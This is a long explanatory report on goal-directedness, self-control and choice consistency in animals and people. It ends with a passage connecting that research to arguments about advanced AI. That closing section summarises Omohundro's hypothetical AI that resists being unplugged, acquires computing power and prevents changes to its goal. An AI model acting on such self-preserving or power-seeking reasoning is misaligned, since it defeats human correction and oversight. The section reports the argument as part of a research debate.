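The chimpanzees in the competitive games kept changing their choices, but always to get the same cubes of apple. Psychologists have long regarded pursuing a fixed goal by varied means as a sign of mind. On their view, varied behavior can be evidence of a steady goal, so an observer who measures only how much an animal's actions vary could mistake a determined animal for an inconsistent one.

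### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move straight toward their target if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way around. The filings' path is fixed and they reach the magnet only by accident, whereas Romeo's goal is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely. James concluded that behavior shows mind when it pursues a future end and involves a choice of means.

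This criterion is easy to meet. A frog trapped under an upturned jar of water will swim up, meet the glass, and explore until it gets out under the rim. James reports that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often managed this too. Even a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if an experimenter has amputated that foot, it will often use the left one. A second reflex that starts when the irritation continues would produce the same result, though some of James's contemporaries saw the behavior as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. James compared the regularity of such movements to a jumping jack's.

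Later psychologists added further criteria. In the 1920s William McDougall listed several marks of purposive behavior, among them that the animal keeps trying, varies its movements, and stops once it achieves a particular result. Edward Tolman, in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), emphasized that the animal should also learn which attempts work. An experiment that D. A. Macfarlane published in 1930 supported describing behavior as purposive. Rats that had learned to swim through a maze made few errors when they had to wade through it instead, so they had learned more than a chain of swimming movements.

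The philosopher Ernest Nagel combined two of these marks in 1977. In his terms, a system has plasticity if it can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistence if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. His example was the human body, which keeps the water content of blood at about 90%. A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so Nagel had to add another condition to exclude it.

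In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) argues that no definition of this kind has succeeded, because behavior alone leaves too many possible goals. For example, some plankton move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light might suggest that their goal is a constant light level, but the benefit probably comes from something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. An animal can also pursue a goal it will never reach, like a salmon swimming toward a home stream that has dried up. These are good objections to a definition, but plasticity and persistence can still be evidence of a goal, especially if an experimenter controls the obstacles.

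### Variety in actions and in outcomes

Suppose one animal reaches food on every trial and uses each of four routes a quarter of the time. The entropy of its actions, the measure used earlier for the rodents' escape paths, is

−4 × (1/4 × log₂ 1/4) = 2 bits.

Suppose one animal varies its actions but always reaches the same outcome. The entropy of its outcomes is 0 bits. Another animal always takes the same route, which is blocked half the time. Its actions have an entropy of 0 bits, and its outcomes, food or no food, have an entropy of 1 bit.

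However, the first animal may not have a goal. If all four routes are always open, it could wander at random and still find food every time. To rule this out, an experimenter could close two routes at random before each trial and make the closures visible to the animal.

| Animal | Entropy of actions | Entropy of outcomes | Entropy of actions if the observer knows which routes are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
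| Always takes the same route | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Picks any of the four routes at random | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Picks evenly between the two open routes | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Of the last two animals, the wanderer finds food half the time, while the other always does. Their routes look equally erratic to an observer who sees nothing else, but the choices of the animal that always finds food become easier to predict once the observer knows about the obstacles. The closed options on the grackles' puzzle boxes were similar obstacles.

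### Does the animal want the outcome?

An animal can also get around obstacles by following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and will take long detours to reach them, even when the detour hides the prey from view. They scan the terrain before setting off, which looks like planning. Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, describes experiments suggesting that the spider only responds to horizontal lines in its field of vision as it goes. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson argued in 2016 that *Portia* does plan its detours, so this explanation is disputed, but a successful detour alone doesn't show whether the spider planned it.

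A more direct test is to change how much the animal wants the outcome. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard experiment in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and got another kind free. The researchers then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food, so each group came to dislike one kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

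Rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than the others. Pressing had never brought them food they disliked, so they could not have learned directly to press less. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food. The final test had to be run without food because a rat that got the disliked pellets again could have learned from them to stop pressing.

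Dickinson calls a rat's lever pressing a habit if it continues when the rat no longer wants the food. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they no longer wanted the food, but rats trained with 500 did not. The extra practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. Both groups pressed the same lever, and variation in their pressing from one occasion to the next would not have distinguished them.

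Animals with very different brains pass versions of this test. Rhesus macaques that have eaten their fill of one food choose objects that hide a different food. Nicola Clayton and Dickinson found in 1999 that scrub-jays that had eaten their fill of one food searched mainly where they had hidden the other. In a test that used video clips as rewards, older children stopped choosing a clip they had grown bored with, but the youngest, aged between one and two, kept choosing it. Human adults may be hard to push into habits. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to instill habits in adults through extra training had failed.

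These procedures differ too much to be used to rank the species, and a test that rats pass can't separate moderately capable animals from very capable ones. Dickinson's full definition also requires an animal to be sensitive to whether its action causes the outcome. Okasha considers this too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to learn such causal relationships. On either definition, goal-directed action is not limited to animals with the largest brains. Capable species might still differ from others in how well they keep to a goal when tempted away from it.

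### Self-control in 36 species

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) is the largest comparison of self-control, with 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. It used two tasks. In the cylinder task, animals practiced with an opaque tube, then had to reach food in a transparent one through an open end. In the A-not-B task, an animal found food under container A three times, then watched the experimenter move the food from A to container B and had to search B.

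Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.53 across the 23 species that took both). Absolute brain volume explained 43 to 60% of the variation between species in the cylinder scores and the combined scores. Relative brain size explained 33% of the variation in the combined scores when measured by encephalization quotient (EQ), but only 3% when measured by another method. The Asian elephants had the largest brains in the study and the lowest score on A-not-B.

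Primates with higher scores also had more varied diets. Brain volume and dietary variety together explained 80% of the differences in scores between primate species. MacLean and colleagues suggest that animals with more self-control may be better at trying new foods, or that a broad diet may help a species support a large brain.

It is unclear how much these tasks have to do with keeping to a goal. The transparent tube is much like Romeo's wall, in that the food stays the same and the animal has to give up the direct path to it. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that this is only the inhibition of a movement. By his definition, self-control requires a choice between two rewards, where the better one takes longer or takes more effort to get. The tube task doesn't offer the animal a smaller reward sooner.

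The link with brain size is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to 25 birds. Ravens succeeded on every trial, jackdaws on 97% and New Caledonian crows on 92%. Chimpanzees had scored 100% and gorillas 94%, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats also score highly and concludes that apparatus size matters more than brain size. Audet and colleagues found no clear link between cylinder scores and brain size among passerines.

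Experience with transparent surfaces is another problem. All of Kabadayi and colleagues' birds had it before testing. In the original study, four of the seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests that some of these birds were still learning what a transparent tube is. The A-not-B scores came from a single trial per animal, and the researchers counted a search under a third container, which had never held food, as a failure of self-control. An animal that guessed at random therefore had a two-in-three chance of failing.

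The newest reanalysis complicates Beran's distinction. In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalyzed results from five tasks that another team had given to seven primate species, and found that the tasks measured two separate abilities. One group contained A-not-B and waiting for a larger reward, and the other contained three tasks involving cups, a screen and a swinging door. Seven species are very few for this kind of analysis, so the grouping could easily change with more data.

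Dunbar and Shultz argue that self-control helps primates keep their groups together more than it helps them find food. However, they measured the demands of foraging by fruit eating and home range size, and left out dietary variety, which had been the strongest ecological predictor in the original study.

### Waiting for something better

Tests of delayed gratification meet Beran's definition. An animal can take a less preferred food now or wait for a better one, so it has to hold on to a goal despite temptation. In an interview for GBH's *why cuttlefish are smarter than we thought* (2021), the biologist Alexandra Schnell said that rats, chickens and pigeons wait only several seconds, while chimpanzees, crows and parrots can wait up to several minutes. These figures roughly fit the idea that more capable species hold goals longer, but they come from different experiments, and a few seconds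 may mean something different to a pigeon than to an ape.

Comparing species on one kind of test is fairer. Beran describes a 2014 analysis by Jeffrey Stevens of how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. Species with larger bodies, larger brains, longer lives or larger home ranges waited longer, but brain size relative to body size did not predict waiting. Because the four traits are correlated, the analysis can't show that larger brains caused the longer waits. Small animals use energy faster, so they may have good reason to eat sooner.

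Comparing individuals within a species avoids much of this problem. Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. If a chimpanzee chose the larger reward, the pieces of food arrived within reach one by one and stopped coming as soon as it ate any, so it had to keep resisting food it could already take. Capuchins given this task often chose the larger reward and then ate so soon that they got less food than the small reward offered.

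The chimpanzees also took tests of other abilities, such as comparing quantities and following a person's gaze, none of which measured self-control directly. Their general score was most closely related to how well they waited once they had chosen to wait, and less closely to how often they chose the larger reward. This is some of the best evidence that more capable animals are better at keeping to a goal, although calmer or more cooperative chimpanzees might have done better on both the tests and the waiting.

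*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with better task-based delay of gratification skills* (Hopkins, Cox and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 88 chimpanzees. People rated the chimpanzees that waited efficiently as more intelligent and less impulsive. These ratings are weaker evidence than test scores, because patience alone may make a chimpanzee seem clever.

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Schnell and colleagues tested this link in animals only distantly related to apes. The cuttlefish could take one food immediately or wait for a better one visible in a transparent chamber. Their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, and those that waited longest did best on a learning test in which the rewarded choice was later switched. Only six animals completed the study, and two others refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge.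 Cuttlefish spend much of their lives sitting still in camouflage, so waiting may come easily to them for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

In Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), *Waiting for a better possibility*, ten Eurasian jays could have bread or cheese at once or a mealworm later. When the alternative was their second favorite food, the longest each bird would wait ranged from 20 to 320 seconds. The jays' ranking on this test was almost the same as their ranking on five tests of memory and learning. The correlation, which compares every pair of birds, was 0.956, equivalent to 44 of the 45 pairs being in the same order. When the alternative was their third favorite food, the correlation for nine birds was 0.722, equivalent to 31 of 36 pairs.

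These correlations are surprisingly high for behavioral tests, and one factor explained 93.4% of the variation in the five learning and memory scores, compared with the usual 40% or so. Something other than intelligence, such as how comfortable a bird was in the test compartment, might have affected the jays' performance on all the tests. The waiting test also required learning, because symbols on the drawers showed whether the mealworm would become available. Schnell and colleagues trained the birds on the symbols first, and the jays gave up sooner when the worm was unobtainable. Still, a bird that had learned the symbols better would have had more reason to wait.

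Children who wait longer tend to do better academically. However, *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children* notes a critique by Tyler Watts and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that this link shrank by about two-thirds once they allowed for family background, home environment and earlier cognitive ability.

### Planning in apes and ravens

Waiting is easier to interpret when the animal can see the reward, but some experiments test whether an animal will prepare for a reward that is hours away. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans could choose a tool, carry it out of the room and bring it back when they next needed it, in some cases 14 hours later. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested ravens that had learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Given a choice of objects when the box was absent, the ravens usually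 took the stone. They used it when the box came back, even after 17 hours, and often preferred it to a small piece of food available immediately.

One explanation is that the ravens imagined the box and kept the stone to open it. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues replied that the stone might have become attractive because using it had brought good food. Johan Lind showed in a 2018 simulation that ordinary associative learning could produce similar choices. In his model, an object that regularly leads to a reward acquires value of its own. If the stone becomes more valuable than the small piece of food, the simulated bird takes the stone without representing the future.

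The simulation means that the ravens' choices are not clear evidence of planning, though it doesn't show that real ravens learn this way. A better test would set what an animal wants now against what it will want later. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tried this with scrub-jays in 2007. They fed the jays one food until the birds tired of it, then let them store food for a time when they would want that food again. The jays came to store more of the food they would want later, but only after some experience with the procedure. This result is harder to explain by association, but learning from earlier trials could still have contributed.

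### More goals to pursue

Persisting toward a goal is different from having only one goal. Okasha points out that people often fail Nagel's test of persistence because, when one attempt fails, they may give up or do something else instead of trying another way. People are more capable than thermostats but pursue their goals less consistently.

More capable animals may have more goals that can interrupt one another. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* describes a female chimpanzee who knew where food was hidden but learned not to go to it when a dominant male could take it from her. To someone who didn't know about the food, she might have seemed uninterested in it. Her behavior fits the single goal of getting the food, though she may also have wanted to avoid a fight.

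Social life creates clearer conflicts. Dunbar and Shultz describe how primates in stable groups stop feeding when the others want to rest, and stop resting when the others want to feed, to stay together, whereas grazing animals in loose herds tend to drift apart. Male hamadryas baboons may leave a weaker rival's female alone if she seems strongly attached to him, even when they know from experience that they could beat him. If a researcher recorded only feeding or only contests over females, these primates would look less persistent than animals with simpler social lives. They may be giving up some food or a mating opportunity to avoid larger losses.

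The entropy of outcomes can also be misleading when an animal has several goals. Suppose an animal divides its time equally among feeding, grooming, resting and watching for predators, and always succeeds at whichever it is doing. Its outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 0 for an animal that only ever feeds. The difference doesn't measure how well either animal pursues a particular goal. An observer who knew when the first animal was hungry, tired or in danger might predict most of its switches between activities.

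Capable species plausibly have more goals, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as one goal, since finding food could be a single goal or a separate one for each kind of food. Living in stable groups is also an imperfect guide to capability, since orangutans are largely solitary and scored 99% on the cylinder task. Evidence from chimpanzees suggests that more capable individuals are better at pursuing a chosen goal to completion, but they could still have many goals and switch between them often. Formal tests of maximization address the separate question of whether an animal trades off its goals consistently, by offering it the same alternatives in different combinations.

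## Consistency of choice: do animals behave like maximizers?

An animal that feeds, grooms and watches for predators has to give up some of one activity to do more of another. In economics, these trade-offs count as consistent if a single *utility function* fits the animal's choices. A utility function assigns each option a number, and it fits if the animal always picks the available option with the highest number. The animal doesn't have to know the numbers or calculate anything, because maximizing utility in this sense is a property of its choices, whatever process produces them.

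### Three meanings of rationality

In 2006 the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational" behavior. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that the behavior comes from sound reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent with one another, and biologists mean that behavior promotes fitness, an animal's success in surviving and reproducing. Bateson (2010) notes that Aristotle thought rationality set people apart from other animals, a view that is easiest to defend if rationality means sound reasoning.

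Consistent choices do not always improve an animal's fitness. An animal that always chose the smaller of two meals would be consistent but might starve. One that occasionally tries a poorer feeding place, in case it has improved, is inconsistent, but this may help it survive. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, conclude from such cases that the economists' rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behavior.

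### The rules that a maximizer must follow

The best-known rule is transitivity. An animal that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, because no set of numbers can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers test versions of transitivity that allow for errors. Suppose an animal picks A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 80%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two figures.

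A second rule, regularity, is that adding an option to a menu should not make an animal choose any of the existing options more often, though it may choose them less often.

Revealed preference theory applies the same idea to quantities and prices. Suppose a shopper has 10 coins to spend on two goods. When the first good costs 1 coin and the second costs 2, the shopper spends all 10 coins on 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. The reverse bundle, 4 of the first and 2 of the second, would have cost only 8, so the shopper apparently prefers the original bundle. Then the prices swap, and the shopper spends 10 coins on the reverse bundle, although the original one would now have cost only 8. If more is always better, no utility function fits both purchases.

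The economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such a contradiction is. It is the largest share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. Here the rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 coins each time. If we count a bundle as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget, the two purchases no longer conflict, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

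Two purchases are a weak test. Someone who spent the whole budget at random would contradict themselves only if they bought fewer than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times. Each purchase could include up to 10 units of that good, so the chance is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. Good experiments therefore use many choices. If none of them conflict, even through longer chains, Afriat proved that some utility function fits them all. (Related theorems appear in arguments about how advanced AI will behave.)

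### Inconsistent choices with and without brains

Some of the clearest violations come from the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no neurons that creeps toward food. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5% oatmeal under bright light, which damages them. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds moved toward each patch equally often. When the researchers added a dark patch with only 1% oatmeal, the slime moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80% of them went to the 3% patch and 20% to the bright one.

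The third patch was a decoy, meaning it was clearly worse than one of the original options but not clearly worse than the other. Decoys also influence people choosing beer or batteries. The usual explanation is that people compare options with each other instead of judging each on its own.

In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) tested how a decoy affected the choices of 16 wild rufous hummingbirds. The birds could drink from two kinds of artificial flower, a sweeter one with 15 microliters of 40% sugar solution and a larger one with 45 microliters of 30% solution. The decoy held 10 microliters at 35%, so it had less volume and was less sweet than the sweeter flower, but it was sweeter than the larger one. A bird that ranked the flowers on each quality and added up the ranks would prefer the sweeter flower more strongly once the decoy was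 present, because the decoy would push the larger flower from second to third in sweetness.

Seven birds violated regularity, which means their preferences depended on the other options. But six of the seven drank more often from the larger flower, the opposite of what the explanation for people predicts. This is surprising because the larger flowers had also become scarcer, with 6 on each board of 18 instead of 9.

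The gray jays from the start of this report broke the transitivity rule. Twelve wild jays in Ontario chose between one raisin 28 centimeters inside a wire tube, two raisins at 42 centimeters, and three at 56 centimeters. Going farther in presumably seemed more dangerous. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options. On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time and two over three 82% of the time. Strong transitivity would require them to choose one raisin over three at least 82% of the time, but they did so only 48%.

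None of the jays had a clear circular preference, since none reliably preferred three raisins to one after a correction for multiple tests. Their choices would make sense if they would risk going deeper for two extra raisins but not for one.

In 1994, Sharoni Shafir found intransitive preferences in some honeybees choosing among artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and tube depth. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a full circle in nematode worms, which preferred one odor to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A group can show this pattern even if every member is consistent, just as voters with different rankings can produce a circular majority, but the researchers ruled that out. They adjusted the doses to find a combination that produced the circle, so the result shows that worms can be intransitive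 but not how often they are.

Decoys also affect macaques' choices. In 2015 Audrey Parrish and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pick the larger of two rectangles, then sometimes added a third, smaller one as a decoy. The monkeys rarely chose the decoy, but they made fewer mistakes when it had the same orientation as the largest rectangle and more when it had the same orientation as the other. Because this task had a right answer, the decoy may have affected how the monkeys saw the rectangles rather than what they wanted.

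Decoys also influence the choices of frogs and fish, but the conditions that cause these inconsistent choices are still poorly understood (Hemingway, 2021).

### Species that pass

Other experiments have found animals choosing much as a maximizer would. In 2013 Tiago Monteiro and colleagues trained starlings on five options that differed in the delay before food arrived, or on six that differed in the probability of food. The birds then chose from sets of two or three. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and adding a third option did not change their relative preference between the other two. An earlier experiment, *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings*, also found that the birds' choices were regular and transitive when the food sources differed in how variable the delay was.

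*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) gave mice water rewards that differed either in volume or in probability, and the mice were consistent too. In both this experiment and Monteiro's, the options differed in only one respect at a time, whereas the jays, bees, hummingbirds and slime moulds had to trade one quality against another. Consistency is easy when only one quality varies, because an animal that always prefers the shorter wait, for example, can contradict itself only by mistake.

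This difference explains a lot, but not everything. When Hurly and Oseen offered hummingbirds flowers that differed only in how variable their nectar was, the birds preferred the less variable flower when they had two options, but the intermediate one when they had three. All four birds tested with both sets violated regularity.

Primates have also passed tests that involve trade-offs. In 2006 Keith Chen and colleagues taught capuchins to trade metal tokens for food. When they made one food cheaper and adjusted the number of tokens to compensate, the monkeys bought more of it, as revealed preference theory predicts. But presentation also affected the monkeys' choices. They preferred a trader who showed one piece of apple and sometimes added another to a trader who showed two and sometimes took one away, although both gave the same amount on average. A utility function based only on the amount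 of apple would not predict this preference.

The most detailed test is *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017), in which two rhesus monkeys chose between two bundles, each containing set amounts of two drinks, such as blackcurrant juice and water. The researchers varied the amount of one drink until a monkey chose each bundle half the time, which showed that it valued them equally. They repeated this hundreds of times to map how much of one drink a monkey would give up for another. One monkey, for example, gave up about 0.2 milliliters of blackcurrant juice to get 0.1 milliliters of grape juice.

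The researchers then tested whether the monkeys' preferences were transitive. In the most demanding tests, the monkeys violated transitivity in an average of 0.4 to 8.5% of trials, and an index modeled on Afriat's ranged from 0.83 to 1. A bundle that a monkey preferred to one alternative remained its favorite when the researchers added a second. The monkeys usually, but not always, picked the best bundle. They had also practiced for months with the same kinds of reward, unlike wild jays and hummingbirds.

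*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new home are, in some situations, unaffected by a decoy. In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found that a decoy did sway single ants choosing between the same kinds of nests. In a colony, most ants visit only one or two of the nests, so few of them make the comparison that misleads a single ant. The colony therefore chose more consistently than single ants did, although its members were no more intelligent.

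### When needs change between choices

Suppose an animal eats when its food reserves are lower than its water reserves and drinks when they are higher, and each meal or drink adds two units to the matching reserve. If it starts with three units of food and four of water, it eats. It then has five of food and four of water, so it drinks, and it continues to alternate. Its preference would appear to reverse with each choice, although it follows the same rule throughout. The shopper with 10 coins might have had an equally good reason to buy different bundles on different days.

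Pastor-Bernier and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of change. After drinking 100 to 175 milliliters of grape juice, a monkey would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape. If the researchers had mixed these trials with the others, the monkey would have looked much less consistent than it was.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that some reported violations arose because the experiments accidentally changed the animals' state. Researchers can describe the options to people, but an animal has to learn them by trying them repeatedly. If one of the options is a poor decoy, the animal gets less food during the experiment and may become hungrier. In their experiments with starlings, a decoy affected choices when it also changed the birds' state, but not when the researchers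 kept their state the same.

Hunger could also explain some of the hummingbirds' behavior. The decoy flowers gave less energy than the others, and a bird that had wasted visits on them might have had more reason to drink from the larger flower. Bateson and colleagues did not measure the birds' energy reserves, so this is only a guess. Hunger is a less convincing explanation for Latty and Beekman's slime moulds, which made a single choice and did not have to learn about the decoy through repeated feeding.

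An animal may also learn something about the future from the options available now. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* summarizes a theoretical paper that makes this argument. For instance, a bird might sensibly take a risk on a better source of food only because it sees a poor but reliable one nearby, which it can fall back on if the gamble fails.

Starlings also carry over what they learned in one setting to another. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds learned about two options that both took 10 seconds to bring food. One was the faster option in its training context, and the other was the slower option in a different context. When the birds later chose between them, they picked the one that had been faster 69.7% of the time. So the species that passed the tests with one quality can fail when its memory of an option depends on what else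 was available.

In another experiment, starlings consistently preferred an option that signaled early whether food was coming, even though the other option brought food more often. They ranked the signals correctly when they could choose between them directly, so they were not confused about the odds, according to *Irrational choice and the value of information*. The researchers suggest that such information is useful in the wild, where a bird that learns a prey is unobtainable can look for another, but in the experiment the birds could do nothing with it. Their choices may therefore have been orderly even though they did not maximize food, which is what the experimenter was measuring.

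### Stanovich's argument

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that people's greater capability could make them less consistent than other animals. He accepted that people often violate the rules of consistent choice and that other animals mostly follow them, and he gave three reasons why a simpler mind might find the rules easier to follow.

People take more of the context into account. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite dinner guest who won't take the last apple in a bowl but will take one if there are two. An animal that considered only the fruit would take an apple both times.

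People also value some actions for what they stand for. A person might refuse to sell a wedding ring at a price that would easily buy an identical one. Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish not to want it, and so might buy a pack on Monday and throw it away on Tuesday.

Stanovich also discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers. Keith Jensen and colleagues reported in 2007 that chimpanzees accepted nearly anything above zero. People also accepted more unfair offers after researchers disrupted their right prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, which suggests that this region helps people put fairness ahead of money.

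But someone who always rejects unfair offers is consistent, and is maximizing something other than money. The dinner guest is consistent too, if "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. But anyone who describes options in enough detail can make any set of choices look consistent. Stanovich acknowledges that researchers have to decide which differences between situations should count. The smoker is a better example for him, because redescribing the cigarettes doesn't remove the conflict.

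His premise about animals has the more serious problem. Slime moulds break the rules of consistent choice even though they have no social norms and don't wish for different preferences. Complex values may well make people less consistent, but they can't be the general explanation for inconsistency.

Circular preferences may also be rarer in people than Stanovich's argument suggests. In *Risky decision making*, researchers predicted circular preferences among three gambles. Gamble A offered a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. Gamble B was the same except that it paid $12 instead of $14. Gamble C offered an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. A is better than B, and B is better than C, but many students choose C over A, perhaps because its second prize looks so much larger. Students who made that mistake but correctly preferred A to B and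 B to C would have circular preferences. After the researchers allowed for random mistakes, very few participants, if any, truly had such preferences.

In another test with gambles, however, 7 of 22 people showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) note in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that violations of transitivity turn up regularly in experiments with people. It is hard to tell real circular preferences from noise, and few animal studies have tried to do this as carefully as studies of people have.

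### Probability matching

Some of the best evidence for Stanovich's comparison comes from guessing games. Suppose a red lamp lights up at random on 70% of trials and a green lamp on the other 30%. Someone who always bets on red will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead bet on red about 70% of the time and green about 30%, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right on only 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Mixing can be the best strategy against an opponent who tries to predict your choices, but in this game your bets don't affect which lamp lights up.

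Pigeons have done better than people on a related problem. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem. A pigeon chose one of three keys, one of the other two went dark, and the bird could stay with its choice or switch. Switching wins two-thirds of the time. The pigeons switched on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Students given 200 trials went from switching 57% of the time to 66%. Switching about two-thirds of the time, as the students ended up doing, wins about 56% of trials, compared with 67% for always switching.

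The pigeons had far more practice, so training may explain some of the gap. People may also match because they are looking for a pattern. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found in 2008 that people who matched when the outcomes were random were more likely to find a pattern when there was one. On this explanation, matching results from a search that would often be useful outside the laboratory. As with the rigidity of people who had learned a rule too well, a useful habit produces a poor result in an unusual test.

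Results from other species don't fit a simple contrast between pigeons and people. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman reported that fish tended to match in problems where rats and monkeys more often settled on the better option. That would make the more capable animals closer to maximizers, although later work showed that the results depend on the training procedure. In 2003 Richard West and Stanovich himself found that students with higher scores on a college entrance test were more likely to choose the maximizing strategy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater cognitive ability caused matching.

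### Ability and consistency among people

Tests of economic choice agree with West and Stanovich's result. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published an experiment with more than 1,000 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The price of each account varied, so the researchers could calculate Afriat's index for every participant. The average was about 0.88. People with more education scored higher, and those whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth.

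Education is only an indirect measure of cognitive ability. Stephen Burks and colleagues measured it directly in 2009, giving about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States tests of abstract reasoning, arithmetic and planning. The trainees also chose repeatedly between a lottery and a sure payment that changed from one question to the next. A consistent person should switch from the lottery to the sure payment at most once as the payment rises. Trainees with higher test scores were more likely to choose consistently.

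Children's choices also become more consistent with age. William Harbaugh and colleagues reported in 2001 that 11-year-olds choosing between bundles of snacks contradicted themselves less than 7-year-olds did, and about as little as university students.

These results don't refute Stanovich, because the experiments left out most of what his argument depends on. Dividing money between two accounts doesn't involve manners, symbols or conflicts over what to want, and people who are good at arithmetic or reading graphs will make fewer mistakes. More capable people could be more consistent in such tasks and still be torn more often about whom to marry. But no experiment has shown that they are torn more often, while studies using several different tests have linked ability to consistency in simple choices.

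The evidence doesn't show that consistency rises or falls with cognitive ability across species. Slime moulds, worms, bees, birds and monkeys have broken the rules of consistent choice, and mice, starlings and ant colonies have followed them. The results seem to depend more on whether the options differ in one quality or two, how much practice the animal has had and whether its needs stay constant. Nobody has given the same test to many species under equal conditions and compared the results with a separate measure of cognitive ability. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of intelligence, since a simple device that always turned toward the brightest of several lamps would never violate transitivity or regularity.

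## The argument from animals to AI

The rules of consistent choice that zoologists test on jays and starlings also appear in a debate about advanced AI. Many researchers who worry about such systems expect them to be goal-maximizers, which pursue one fixed objective as far as they can. If that objective differed even slightly from what people want, a powerful enough maximizer could do enormous damage. Sohl-Dickstein used animals, among other examples, to argue that advanced AI systems probably won't be goal-maximizers, because more intelligent creatures seem less single-minded.

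### Why many expect a goal-maximizer

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Nobody has programmed it to protect itself, but it has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it could not win games while switched off. It also has reasons to acquire more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. Omohundro argued that such "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone counteracts them. He also argued that systems able to improve themselves will come to represent their goals as utility functions.

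The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Neither thesis shows that an AI will have one fixed goal. To argue for that, people have often relied on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that inconsistent agents lose resources.

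Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each trade it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays to swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. It now has the same apple and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

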